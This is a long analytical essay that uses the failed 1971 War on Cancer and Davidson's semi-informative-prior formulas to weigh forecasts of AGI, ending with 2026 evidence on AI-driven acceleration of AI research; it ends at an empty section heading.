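The formula treats serial time as constant, but people have often found ways to shorten it. A new technique such as gene cloning turns years of waiting into routine work for every later project. Regulators can also accept earlier evidence. Since 1992 the FDA has been able to approve drugs for serious diseases on the basis of a surrogate endpoint, an early sign that should predict whether patients will live longer or feel better. The company has to run a further trial, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if that trial does not confirm the benefit.

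Imatinib benefited from this rule. The FDA approved it based on early signs of response. Researchers did not report until 2006 that 89 percent of patients were alive after five years, and waiting for that result would have kept the drug from most patients for another five years. The decision was risky, since Druker had worried that the early responses would not last, but it turned out well.

The speed made the evidence less precise. Researchers had started a trial of more than 1,000 patients to compare imatinib with interferon, the standard treatment. After a year and a half, patients on imatinib were doing so much better that the researchers moved almost everyone onto it. That was clearly right for the patients, but it left no interferon group to compare after five years. The Lasker Foundation takes its five-year survival figure for interferon, about 60 percent, from other studies, whose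 patients may have differed.

When a drug's benefit is smaller, such shortcuts can mislead. PSA tends to rise as prostate cancer grows, but it does not cause the growth, so a drug could lower a patient's PSA without extending his life. Sotorasib slowed lung cancer without helping patients live longer. Budish and colleagues assume a perfect surrogate in their theoretical analysis of the benefits, and they warn that a bad one could attract more research without saving anyone. Their real-world evidence comes from blood cancers, where the early signs seem unusually reliable.

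Heart disease is the best example of what a good surrogate can do. Companies got most modern heart drugs approved by showing that the drugs lowered blood pressure or cholesterol, without waiting to count heart attacks. They could do this because the federally funded Framingham Heart Study had followed people for decades and found that both measures predicted heart disease. That wait was as long as any, but it had to happen only once, because companies could use the result for every later drug of the same kind. A company has little reason to pay for such a study, since its competitors would benefit just as much. Public money can therefore shorten even the serial part of research, if somebody starts following patients long before the drugs exist.

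## What would an effort-indexed forecast have said about cancer?

A forecaster in 1971 could have estimated the chance of a cure without knowing any cancer biology. The NCI had been working on the problem since 1937, and nobody had found a cure in those 34 years. The forecaster could have combined that fact with a guess about how long such ambitious projects usually take to get the probability of a cure within the next five years or the next fifty.

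Tom Davidson developed a method for this kind of forecast at Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), he asks what someone should believe about AGI if they had gone into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and had since heard only how much work people were doing and that AGI had not arrived. The same reasoning applies to cancer, and a forecaster can count either years or research effort.

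### How to forecast from failure alone

The method divides the work into trials, which here are not clinical trials but units of time or effort, each treated as a single chance to reach the goal. Suppose each calendar year is one trial, and every year has the same unknown chance of success. Each year of failure is then some evidence that the chance is low.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the classic rule for such cases. After *n* failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(*n* + 2), as if one success and one failure had happened before the count began. Davidson calls these imaginary results virtual successes and virtual failures. By 2020, AI research had gone 64 years without producing AGI, so the rule gave a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20 percent chance by 2036.

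Davidson thinks these figures are much too high. The same rule would have given AI researchers a 50 percent chance of success in their first year and 91 percent within ten. Ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed in their first year, and people know this before they start.

The remedy is to replace Laplace's 50 percent chance of success on the first trial with a lower one, 1/*N*. If the prior still includes one virtual success, the chance that the next trial succeeds after *n* failures is 1/(*N* + *n*). A forecaster who starts at 1 in 100 would be at 1 in 200 after a hundred failures.

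To get the chance of success in any of the next *m* trials, first work out the chance that they all fail:

(*N* + *n* − 1)/(*N* + *n*) × (*N* + *n*)/(*N* + *n* + 1) × … × (*N* + *n* + *m* − 2)/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, which leaves (*N* + *n* − 1)/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1). The chance of at least one success is therefore

*P* = *m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

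Davidson's central choice for AGI was *N* = 300. With 64 failures by 2020 and 16 more years until 2036, the formula gives a probability of 16/379, or 4.2 percent. The chance of success reaches 50 percent after *N* − 1 trials, so a first-trial probability of 1 in 300 means even odds of success within 299 years.

The more virtual successes a forecaster assumes, the more slowly failure lowers the forecast. After 50 failures, a forecaster who began at 1 in 100 would drop to 1 in 150 with one virtual success, but only to 1 in 105 with ten. Davidson prefers a value between a half and one, and using a half lowers the AGI estimate from 4.2 to 3.6 percent. The starting date matters even less. Counting from 1945, when engineers built the first general-purpose digital computer, gives 4.1 percent.

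The result depends mostly on the first-trial probability. At 1 in 50, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 12 percent, and at 1 in 1,000 it was 1.5 percent. Davidson chose this probability by looking at reference classes, or groups of similar past cases, including ambitious technologies that a scientific field was trying to build, inventions that transformed work and society, and famous mathematical conjectures. He called all the arguments from these classes fairly weak. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a guide to the method, also warns that the choice of reference classes greatly affects the conclusions.

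The economist Robin Hanson reviewed a draft. His *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020) opens by contrasting mathematical papers that state their assumptions at the start with those that make readers search for them. In this case, the assumption to look for is *N*.

### Counting effort instead of years

Davidson's unit of effort, a trial, is a 1 percent rise in the total researcher-years spent on the goal so far. Doubling that total always takes about 70 trials, because 1.01 to the power of 70 is about 2.

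This unit builds in diminishing returns, since 1 percent of a large total is more than 1 percent of a small one. The NCI's spending, measured in 1971 dollars, can roughly stand in for researcher-years. By 1971 the NCI had spent about $2.9 billion, so one more trial cost $29 million, and the 1972 budget paid for about twelve. By 2025 the total was around $42 billion and a trial cost $420 million. The yearly budget now pays for about two trials, although it is more than twice as large as in 1972 after inflation.

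The justification comes from a model of technological progress by the economist Charles Jones:

*dA*/*dt* = *δLA*^*φ*

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers, and *δ* is a constant. The exponent *φ* measures how past progress affects later research. If it is positive, earlier discoveries make researchers more productive, and if it is negative, they make new discoveries harder. When *φ* is less than 1, adding up progress over time makes *A* proportional to *R*^(1/(1−*φ*)), where *R* is the total number of researcher-years so far. For example, if *φ* is one half, *A* grows with the square of *R*, so a 1 percent increase in total research raises the level of technology by about 2 percent.

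Davidson takes *φ* to be below 1, in line with Bloom and colleagues' finding that research productivity falls over time. Davidson also assumes that every 1 percent rise in the level of technology is equally likely to achieve the goal, which is harder to check. This assumption suits a forecaster who has no idea whether the task needs ten times the work already done or ten thousand times.

Davidson considered treating each researcher-year as a trial, with the thousandth counting as much as the first. He thought it unreasonable that, if the number of researchers kept growing exponentially, a forecaster using this unit would give the next year the same chance of success after a million years of failure as after a thousand.

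In the preferred unit, a doubling of total effort counts the same whether it takes five years or fifty. Davidson notes that this leaves out the benefit of spreading research over time. If some steps take a fixed number of years, as they did for imatinib, counting effort this way will overstate how much the sudden increase in a crash program helps.

Changing the unit also means changing the first-trial probability. Davidson assumed that a forecast based on calendar years already allows for ordinary growth in research, which he took to be 4.3 percent a year, the average for all American research from 1930 to 2014. A field growing at that rate goes through about 4.2 trials a year. For both units to give the same forecast for such a field, 299 years must correspond to about 1,265 trials, so *N* becomes 1,266.

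AI research was growing much faster. Davidson estimated from counts of papers that it grew about 11 percent a year, which is equivalent to 10.5 trials a year. The 64 years up to 2020 then contained about 671 failed trials, and the next 16 would contain about 168. The formula gives 168/2,104, or 8 percent, roughly twice the calendar estimate. The chance did not rise in proportion to the growth rate, because faster growth also means more trials have already failed.

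| Unit, for AGI by 2036 | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% rise in total researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% rise in the computing power of the largest system | 2% | 15% | 25% |

These 2021 estimates deliberately ignored what AI systems could do, and Davidson's views later moved far from them. In the 80,000 Hours interview *How quickly AI could transform the world*, Davidson called it "pretty likely" that AI capable of taking control of society would arrive within 20 years.

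### The cancer forecast in both units

Success against cancer has to be treated as a single event, which is awkward because some cancers are now curable and others are not. In the calculation below, success means remedies for cancer in general, which is what the advocates of 1970 seemed to be offering. By that standard, success had not come by 1971 and still has not.

Counting from 1937 gives 34 failures by 1971. If *N* is 300, as for AGI, the chance of a cure was 5/338, or 1.5 percent, within five years and 50/383, or 13 percent, within fifty. The starting date hardly matters here either, since counting from 1900 would lower the two figures only to 1.3 and 12 percent.

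For the effort-based forecast, suppose first that cancer research had grown at the ordinary 4.3 percent a year before 1971. The 34 years to that date would then contain about 144 failed trials. If cumulative effort doubled in the next five years, that would add 70 trials, and the chance of a cure would be 70/1,479, or 4.7 percent. If it rose twentyfold over fifty years, that would add 301 trials, and the chance would be 18 percent.

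The crash program therefore roughly tripled the forecast chance of success within five years, but the forecaster would still have put the chance of failure above 95 percent. A doubling of effort is equivalent to about 16.5 years of research at ordinary growth, which adds little when reaching even odds takes 299 years.

The figures are somewhat lower when based on actual spending. The NCI's inflation-adjusted cumulative spending rose only about 80 percent in the first five years and had reached about 13 times its 1971 level by 2021. The whole field grew faster than the NCI, so its increase may be closer to twentyfold.

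The growth before 1971 is more uncertain. The NCI started with less than $1 million a year, so its cumulative spending had risen at least a thousandfold by 1971. That growth implies about 694 failed trials instead of 144, but 694 is too high for cancer research as a whole, because people had studied the disease long before the NCI existed.

| How effort is counted | Failed trials by 1971 | Cure within 5 years | Cure within 50 years |
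|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 34 | 1.5% | 13% |
| Effort doubles, then reaches 20 times its 1971 level | 144 | 4.7% | 18% |
| NCI spending after 1971, ordinary growth before | 144 | 4.0% | 15% |
| NCI spending both before and after 1971 | 694 | 2.9% | 12% |

In the last row, the effort-based forecast gives a slightly lower fifty-year chance than the calendar-based one. Counting effort does not always make a forecast more hopeful, because a field that has grown quickly has also already made many unsuccessful attempts.

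All the rows based on spending probably still overstate the number of trials after 1971, because scientists' pay has risen faster than inflation, so an inflation-adjusted dollar buys less of their time.

Over fifty years, growth in the War on Cancer was also closer to ordinary than the name suggests. NCI effort reached thirteen times its starting level, while a total growing by 4.3 percent a year would reach about eight times. Most of the unusual growth came in the first few years. With about two trials a year now, a forecaster counting NCI effort would put the chance of a cure in the next year at about 1 in 800, while one counting years would put it at 1 in 389.

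### Whose forecast did the failure count against?

By 2021 there was still no general cure. The forecast based on calendar years had given that outcome an 87 percent chance, and the one based on a twentyfold rise in effort had given it 82 percent. Someone who began with equal trust in the two units should now favor calendar years by 51 to 49. If NCI spending is used both before and after 1971, the lack of a cure very slightly favors effort instead.

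A cure by 1976 would have favored the effort-indexed forecast over the calendar-year forecast by about three to one, assuming that effort had doubled by then. The failure to find one does little to distinguish the two forecasts, because failure was likely under both. About seventy similar crash programs would all have to miss a five-year deadline to favor calendar years by ten to one.

The failure counts heavily against the people who expected a cure by 1976. None of them seems to have stated a probability, but a serious promise presumably meant at least even odds. Even odds are surprisingly hard to get from the formula. Laplace's rule, which Davidson rejected as absurdly optimistic, gives only 5/40, or 12.5 percent, once we include the 34 years since 1937. Counting effort raises the probability, but even with the lowest possible *N*, a doubling after 144 failed trials gives at most 33 percent.

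So anyone who gave even odds must have thought the earlier failures were a poor guide to how the new program would do. Some advocates more or less believed this, because they thought only money and will had been missing. In the formula, this means restarting the count in 1971 with *N* = 6, which gives a 50 percent chance of success within five years. The chance of failing for fifty years is then 5/55, or 9 percent.

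| Forecast made in 1971 | Chance it gave to no cure by 2021 |
|---|---|
| Calendar years from 1937, *N* = 300 | 87% |
| Effort from 1937, *N* = 1,266 | 82% |
| New count from 1971, even odds for each first doubling of effort | 19% |
| New count from 1971, even odds within five years | 9% |
| Even odds in every five-year period, whatever had happened before | 0.1% |

The third row assumes that the advocates meant one doubling of cumulative effort instead of five years, and that effort then rose twentyfold. This makes their forecast look less bad, because a twentyfold rise is only about four doublings and the later ones came slowly.

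The 9 percent is generous because it assumes a forecaster who was unsure how hard the problem was and lowered the odds after every failure. For a forecaster who was certain that each five-year period had a 50 percent chance of success, the probability of ten failures in a row would have been about one in a thousand.

The failure is also evidence about more moderate views, though weaker evidence. Suppose a forecaster in 1937 had given equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1 in 100, 1 in 300 and 1 in 1,000. After 89 years without a cure, the weights would be about 24, 35 and 41 percent. A long failure makes it more likely that the problem is hard, but it does not come close to ruling out the most hopeful of the three probabilities.

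### The failures missing from Davidson's list

Using 1 in 300 for cancer assumes that curing it is comparable to the other ambitious goals that scientific fields have pursued. Davidson's main evidence about those goals is in a supplement, *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, which describes eleven achievements, counting the two milestones in DNA research separately. The fastest was the atom bomb, which took 15 years from 1930, when nobody knew of the strong nuclear force. The slowest was steam power, which took 148 years from the first commercial engine to supply 80 percent of American power. The median time is 75 years and the mean is 78.

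Every item on the list succeeded. Davidson acknowledges this and cuts the first-trial probability by a factor of three to allow for the failures it leaves out. But the supplement has no count of those failures, so the factor of three is a judgment.

The missing cases could change the average considerably. The eleven successes took about 860 years in all, or one success for every 78 years of work. If 25 other projects had each gone on for a century without reaching their goal, they would add 2,500 years and no successes, and the average would fall to one success in 305 years, almost exactly Davidson's figure. His adjustment is therefore about right if there were a little over two such failures for every success.

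The average chance per year is close enough to a first-trial probability to show the effect on the calendar-year forecast for cancer.

| Failures added to the eleven successes | Successes per year of work | Cure by 1976 | Cure by 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 78 | 4.3% | 31% |
| 25, each abandoned after 20 years | 1 in 124 | 3.1% | 24% |
| 11, each lasting 100 years | 1 in 178 | 2.3% | 19% |
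| 25, each lasting 100 years | 1 in 305 | 1.5% | 13% |
| 100, each lasting 100 years | 1 in 987 | 0.5% | 4.7% |

The fifty-year forecast depends more on the number of missing failures than on whether it is based on years or effort. Including cancer's 89 years since 1937 as a single unfinished project only moves the average from 1 in 78 to 1 in 86.

There is no agreed list of failures to add. Davidson's reviewers suggested ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold cheaply, as well as flying to the Moon, which would have looked like one of history's longest failures until 1969. Whether such ambitions belong in the same class as a funded research program is a matter of opinion. *Predicting Long-Term Technological Change* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that much of the debate about AGI is a similarly subjective disagreement, more about how to interpret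 the history of technology than about the technology itself.

Davidson gives two reasons to think AGI resembles the successes. Researchers usually abandon hopeless projects, so a field they have pursued for decades probably has some promise. Most experts also think AGI is possible in principle. Both reasons are weaker for cancer. People would keep paying for cancer research even if its prospects were poor, because the disease kills so many people. The experts of 1971 also had a financial interest in sounding hopeful.

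Another problem with the list is that several of its dates measure how widely people used an invention, such as the year when three billion people were online. Other entries end with something nobody had been aiming for. Physicists in 1895 were not trying to complete the standard model, the theory of particles and forces finished around 1970, because they did not yet know of most of what it describes. The supplement acknowledges that goals announced in advance may succeed less often than open exploration. The War on Cancer had such a goal, which is a reason to give it a lower first-trial probability.

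### Was there ever a first trial?

Some critics object to the idea of a first trial. In Davidson's basic model, the first year of work is the most likely to succeed, because the chance of success only falls after that. But nobody could have cured cancer in 1938. The discoveries that a cure might depend on had to come first, and many of them needed techniques that did not yet exist. Davidson discusses this objection at greatest length in a reply to the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, who reviewed the report.

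One reply is to start the count only once success has become possible. This helps, but it makes the chance of success jump immediately from zero to its highest value. Davidson therefore also tried models in which the goal has several parts.

In the simplest of these, researchers can work on all the parts at once but have to finish every one. Each part follows the usual formula, so the chance of finishing one within *t* years is *t*/(*N* + *t* − 1), and the chance of finishing *k* independent parts is that number raised to the power *k*. The yearly chance of finishing the last part starts near zero, rises for some decades and then slowly declines.

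Davidson kept the probability of AGI within the first hundred years at about 25 percent, so the more parts there are, the easier each one has to be. With ten parts, each has a first-trial probability of about 1 in 17. The probability of AGI by 2036 rose less than one might expect, from 4.2 percent with one part to 5.4 percent with two and 6.9 percent with a hundred. It rose because the model moves some of the probability from the early years, which have already passed without AGI, to later ones.

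The same model, which treats cancer as ten problems, lowers the estimated chance of a cure by the 1976 bicentennial deadline from 1.5 to 1.1 percent and raises the chance by 2021 from 13 to 16 percent.

Davidson also tested a sequential model, in which each step has to wait for the one before. With ten steps, the yearly chance of success stays below the basic model's for about fifty years. After that it is higher, but the two models agree to within a factor of two. Cancer research had gone on for only 34 years by 1971, so the sequential model would probably have given a cure by 1976 less than the basic model's 1.5 percent chance.

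They agree because none of them uses any information about how much work is left. The sequential model allows for the possibility that nine steps are finished and the tenth could come next year. Davidson left this information out on purpose because he thought nobody could judge how many steps to AGI remained. But anyone in 1971 could see that doctors had no cure for most patients with advanced cancers of the lung, colon or pancreas.

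In the ten-part model, each part unfinished in 1971 had a 9 percent chance of being finished by 1976. If three parts were unfinished and progress on one did not help the others, the chance of finishing all three by then was less than 1 in 1,000. The real chance would have been higher, because a drug for one cancer sometimes works against another, but it was probably still well below the basic forecast of 1.5 percent.

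Davidson's last reply is that the trials are only a convenient way to describe uncertainty about the total effort a goal will need. A forecaster could instead choose a curve showing how likely each total is. Davidson argues that any reasonable curve based on the same views about difficulty and failure would change the AGI estimate by less than a factor of two, though he admits the argument is not conclusive. He may be right about forecasts made in real ignorance. But forecasters often know at least that success is not about to happen, and Davidson shows how to include this by adding the ruled-out years to the failures. Ruling out AGI before the end of 2025 cut his overall estimate for 2036 from 8 to 4.6 percent.

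Someone in 1971 could reasonably have ruled out a cure in the first three years, because testing would have taken longer than that even for a drug already in the laboratory. This leaves two years before the deadline, after 37 failures, and the chance of a cure by 1976 falls to 2/338, or 0.6 percent.

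## How far does the cancer case apply to forecasts of AGI?

Someone who doubts that AGI is near could argue from the War on Cancer that forecasters should expect AGI to be late too. AI is receiving a lot of money and insiders are naming dates, but the goal is loosely defined and nobody has a complete theory of how to reach it. Cancer research was in much the same position in 1971, and the promised cure did not come.

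The weight the cancer case deserves in forecasts of AGI depends on how well each part of the comparison holds, and on whether the differences between AI research and cancer research matter more than the similarities.

### Money, dates, goal and theory

AI spending is much larger than cancer funding ever was. Javorsky (2026), in *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer*, compares the NCI's 2025 budget of $7.2 billion with a projected $540 billion of private spending on advanced AI in 2026, 75 times as much. Much of the AI money pays for data centers that also serve customers, so the gap in research spending is smaller. But the difference in scale still weakens the analogy, because disappointing results from a modest budget increase are poor evidence of what a much larger one can do.

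The dates given for AGI also come from people closer to the work than the dates for a cancer cure did. A lobbyist and two politicians tied the cure to 1976, while the scientists avoided naming a year. In AI, Pachocki (2026), the chief scientist of OpenAI, wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that a rapid series of basic advances in training AI models could conceivably come as soon as 2027. AI companies have a financial reason to sound confident, as cancer researchers did. Some of the shortest forecasts, however, come from the AI Futures Project, an outside research group that has no product to sell and wants companies to pause or slow down. People who campaign for a pause might also be too quick to believe that time is short.

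Large funding and target dates are not enough reason to expect AGI forecasts to fail as the cancer forecast did, because the Apollo program had both and landed on the Moon on time. The goal and the state of the theory matter more in judging whether the cancer case applies.

Both goals are loosely defined. "Virtually any cognitive task" doesn't specify which tasks count or who checks them, much as "the conquest of cancer" didn't specify which cancers. Forecasters get around this by predicting narrower milestones. The table lists three that the AI Futures Project defines in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

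| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | The leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks |

Only the last milestone is close to AGI. The other two describe a choice between staff and AI that no company will face, since it can keep both, so people may disagree about whether those milestones have been reached.

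The theory of AI is also incomplete, but AI researchers know how to improve their systems, whereas cancer researchers in 1971 didn't know how to do this for most treatments. Pachocki describes modern AI as the product of a simple process that is hard to interpret, in which a program learns to predict a huge collection of data. Researchers can measure how well it predicts but cannot work out exactly what it will be able to do as a result. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, after Pachocki published OpenAI's measurements, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level.

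### What AI researchers have that cancer researchers lacked

An oncologist who waits for five-year survival figures can complete perhaps eight rounds of trial and correction in a career, while an AI researcher can run a small experiment in hours or weeks. The largest training runs take three to four months by outside estimates, which is still quick by the standards of medicine.

Researchers have also measured the returns to computing power. Loss, the usual measure of how badly a model predicts text, falls along a fairly smooth curve as researchers train with more computing power. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, calls loss an excellent research tool because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after the first stage of training (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). By contrast, nobody in 1971 could have told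 Congress how much another $100 million would change any measure of progress against cancer.

Progress before the goal is reached is easier to see in AI than it was in cancer research. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, combines many tests into one index, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. The best score rose from 144.6 at the end of March 2025 to 158.6 in early March 2026. In 1971, the best overall measure of progress against cancer was the death rate, which was still rising.

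AI systems now do some of the research as well. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models, and Claude's share of the work may differ from its share of the progress. If Claude did that 26 percent instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Larger speed-ups require AI to help with the work people still lead.

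OpenAI has reported a similar trend. Its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, finished 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23 percent in March, according to the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu, 2026). Cancer research has no counterpart to this, because a better leukemia drug did not help chemists design the next one.

These differences are large, but the visible progress may not be typical of all cognitive work. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures and found a clear speed-up in three. The best fit was one trend for ordinary models and another, two to three times as steep, for models trained to reason step by step. All three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so developers can train models on huge numbers of them. The fourth measure, which allowed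 models only five attempts at a problem and no outside tools, showed no speed-up, though it had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models.

Mathematics and programming could therefore be unusually favorable cases for AI, as childhood leukemia was for cancer. The advocates of 1971 mistook childhood leukemia for a typical case.

### How much faster has AI research become?

OpenAI's loss figures show the most dramatic change. Pachocki published results for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code, which the company had kept out of their training. GPT-3.5, from 2022, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

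METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to these figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year from February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

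The sevenfold figure is high partly because earlier progress was so slow. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4 on this measure, although it came almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in those years came mostly from later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for success. Loss does not capture these stages, so AI progress as a whole did not become seven times faster in February.

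*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, offers a less exciting explanation for the change. It argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, the stage that loss measures. When OpenAI fixed the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary human research at once and use computing power that it had been unable to use well before. If so, the steep fall should slow once this backlog runs out. The two explanations imply very different rates for 2027, and a few more models should show which is closer to the truth. The philosopher Toby Ord has worried that the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the test sample was small.

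*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a more direct estimate by a team from METR, which spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The figure could be from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyzes the tests, and it falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. The team was confident that growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not explain the change. It tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up.

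Outsiders cannot fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Two critics have offered other explanations. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024, observes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused the later change, one might expect progress at the industry's frontier to have doubled in speed twice, to four times its old rate, but each company sped up only once. Anthropic may instead have benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI.

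Karthik Tadepalli accepts that Anthropic has sped up but attributes much of the acceleration to more computing power. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong reason to give them more of it for experiments. Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once that extra power is counted (Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*).

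### Ten times the labor for twice the progress

The doubling at Anthropic bears directly on whether twice the effort halves the wait. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, estimates that doubling the speed of progress would take perhaps ten times as much research labor.

The calculation has three steps. A model's overall capability depends on training compute and on better methods, which let researchers get more from the same compute. If *m* is the growth rate from better methods and *c* is the growth rate of compute, total progress is *m* + *c*. To double the total while compute grows as before, methods have to improve at a rate of 2*m* + *c*, which is

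2 + *c*/*m*

times their old rate. If methods and compute had contributed equally, that is three times. If methods had contributed twice as much, it is two and a half. Cotra allows for uncertainty and uses a range of two to three.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Suppose progress in methods grows with the square root of labor and the square root of experiments, multiplied together. The company would then need four to nine times as much labor to make methods improve two to three times as fast without more experiments.

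Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Each improvement takes more work than the last, so labor has to keep rising to sustain the new pace. Cotra therefore raises the estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report that AI multiplies their work by about twelve, which is consistent with that estimate, though people tend to overestimate how much a tool helps them.

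If this is right, AI research has the same diminishing returns that weakened the case for a crash program against cancer. A tenfold increase in one input only doubled the speed. But unlike medical schools, AI can supply a tenfold increase within a year or so.

Cotra adds that AI help is more like letting each researcher think, read and type ten times faster, which is different from hiring nine more people for every researcher. The speedup also shortens steps that have to happen in order, but it does not shorten a three-month training run.

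### What the timeline models assume

Current models of AI progress, unlike the advocates of 1971, include diminishing returns and bottlenecks explicitly. They disagree about how severe these are. Tadepalli uses an equation from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of progress in methods ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

The table shows what it implies before the easy ideas start to run out.

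| Research labor | Research compute | Speed of progress in methods |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Unchanged | 1.5 times |
| 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 10 times | Unchanged | 3.5 times |
| 10 times | 2 times | 4.8 times |
| 10 times | 10 times | 10 times |

Doubling the labor doubles the speed only if the other inputs double too. The equation also helps show why Tadepalli's objection matters, since tripling the speed through labor alone would take about 7.4 times as much labor, but only about 4.2 times as much if the company had also doubled its research compute.

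This kind of equation has no ceiling, since enough labor can always make up for scarce compute. A stricter model treats the scarce input as a hard limit. Readers of an estimate by Kwa, a METR researcher, discussed such a case, in which engineers spend half their time on coding and nothing can speed up the other half. Even instant coding can then only double their output. The same arithmetic limits a crash program with many years of serial work.

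The AI Futures Project's simplest model uses three numbers. It starts from coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers, and assumes that the amount above 1 doubles at a steady rate. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo's middle estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The amount above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the model forecasts an automated coder in May 2028.

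The forecast is sensitive to the doubling time. Surveys of Anthropic's staff, corrected for one unusually strong model, suggested a doubling time of 3.5 months, which moves the date up to November 2027. Uncertainty about the starting point matters less than it seems to. A METR study earlier in the year had measured an uplift as low as 1.04, which METR thought was biased downward. Starting from that figure delays the date by only two years, to spring 2030, because early doublings take no longer than later ones.

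The group's full model includes more of the research process. In August the forecasters began to simulate the training that a company has to do before it can use an improvement, and found that this makes very fast progress less likely. Such training is a serial step of the kind that the cancer advocates left out.

Their forecasts moved several times during 2026. By April, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because AI systems were completing longer coding tasks than expected (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). The later forecasts, shown in the table, assume that companies go as fast as they can, or at least that nobody deliberately slows them down much.

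| Forecast | Milestone | Middle estimate | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated coder | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | Automated coder | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |
| All the group's authors, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 | Not given |
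| All the group's authors, November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35 to 65% chance before 2028 | Not given |

METR's assessment of Anthropic was the biggest influence on the November forecasts. Lifland and colleagues calculate that it implies a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4 percent even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one.

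They then tried several ways of predicting when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. A simple extrapolation of recent progress gave July or September 2027, and extending Anthropic's figures for how much research Claude does gave late 2027. Extending the staff's reports of uplift gave mid-2028. The full model, restricted to the simulations that matched the new 1.7-fold estimate, gave a median of February 2027. These methods share much of their evidence, nearly all of it from one company, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

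A model that gave a probability of less than 4 percent to what happened three months later has a serious fault, and the forecasters say they have not found it. But the fault made their forecast too cautious, whereas the cancer advocates' errors made theirs too optimistic.

Tom Davidson, whose 2021 method did not consider what AI systems could do, has also moved towards shorter timelines, but with more doubt about what comes afterwards. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes a loop in which better AI supplies more research labor, the labor adds to total research effort, and that effort produces better AI. If the loop is strong enough, progress keeps accelerating even if computing power stays fixed.

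Davidson finds the link from better AI to more labor much stronger than expected, but the link from labor to effective research effort looks only slightly stronger. Anthropic's speed-up is evidence against the extreme view that extra labor barely helps without faster growth in compute. It does not test the more moderate view that compute will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. Some new methods may also show their value only in larger models, and more labor cannot replace those models. Davidson concludes that it "could still go either way."

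### Does AI pass the four readiness checks?

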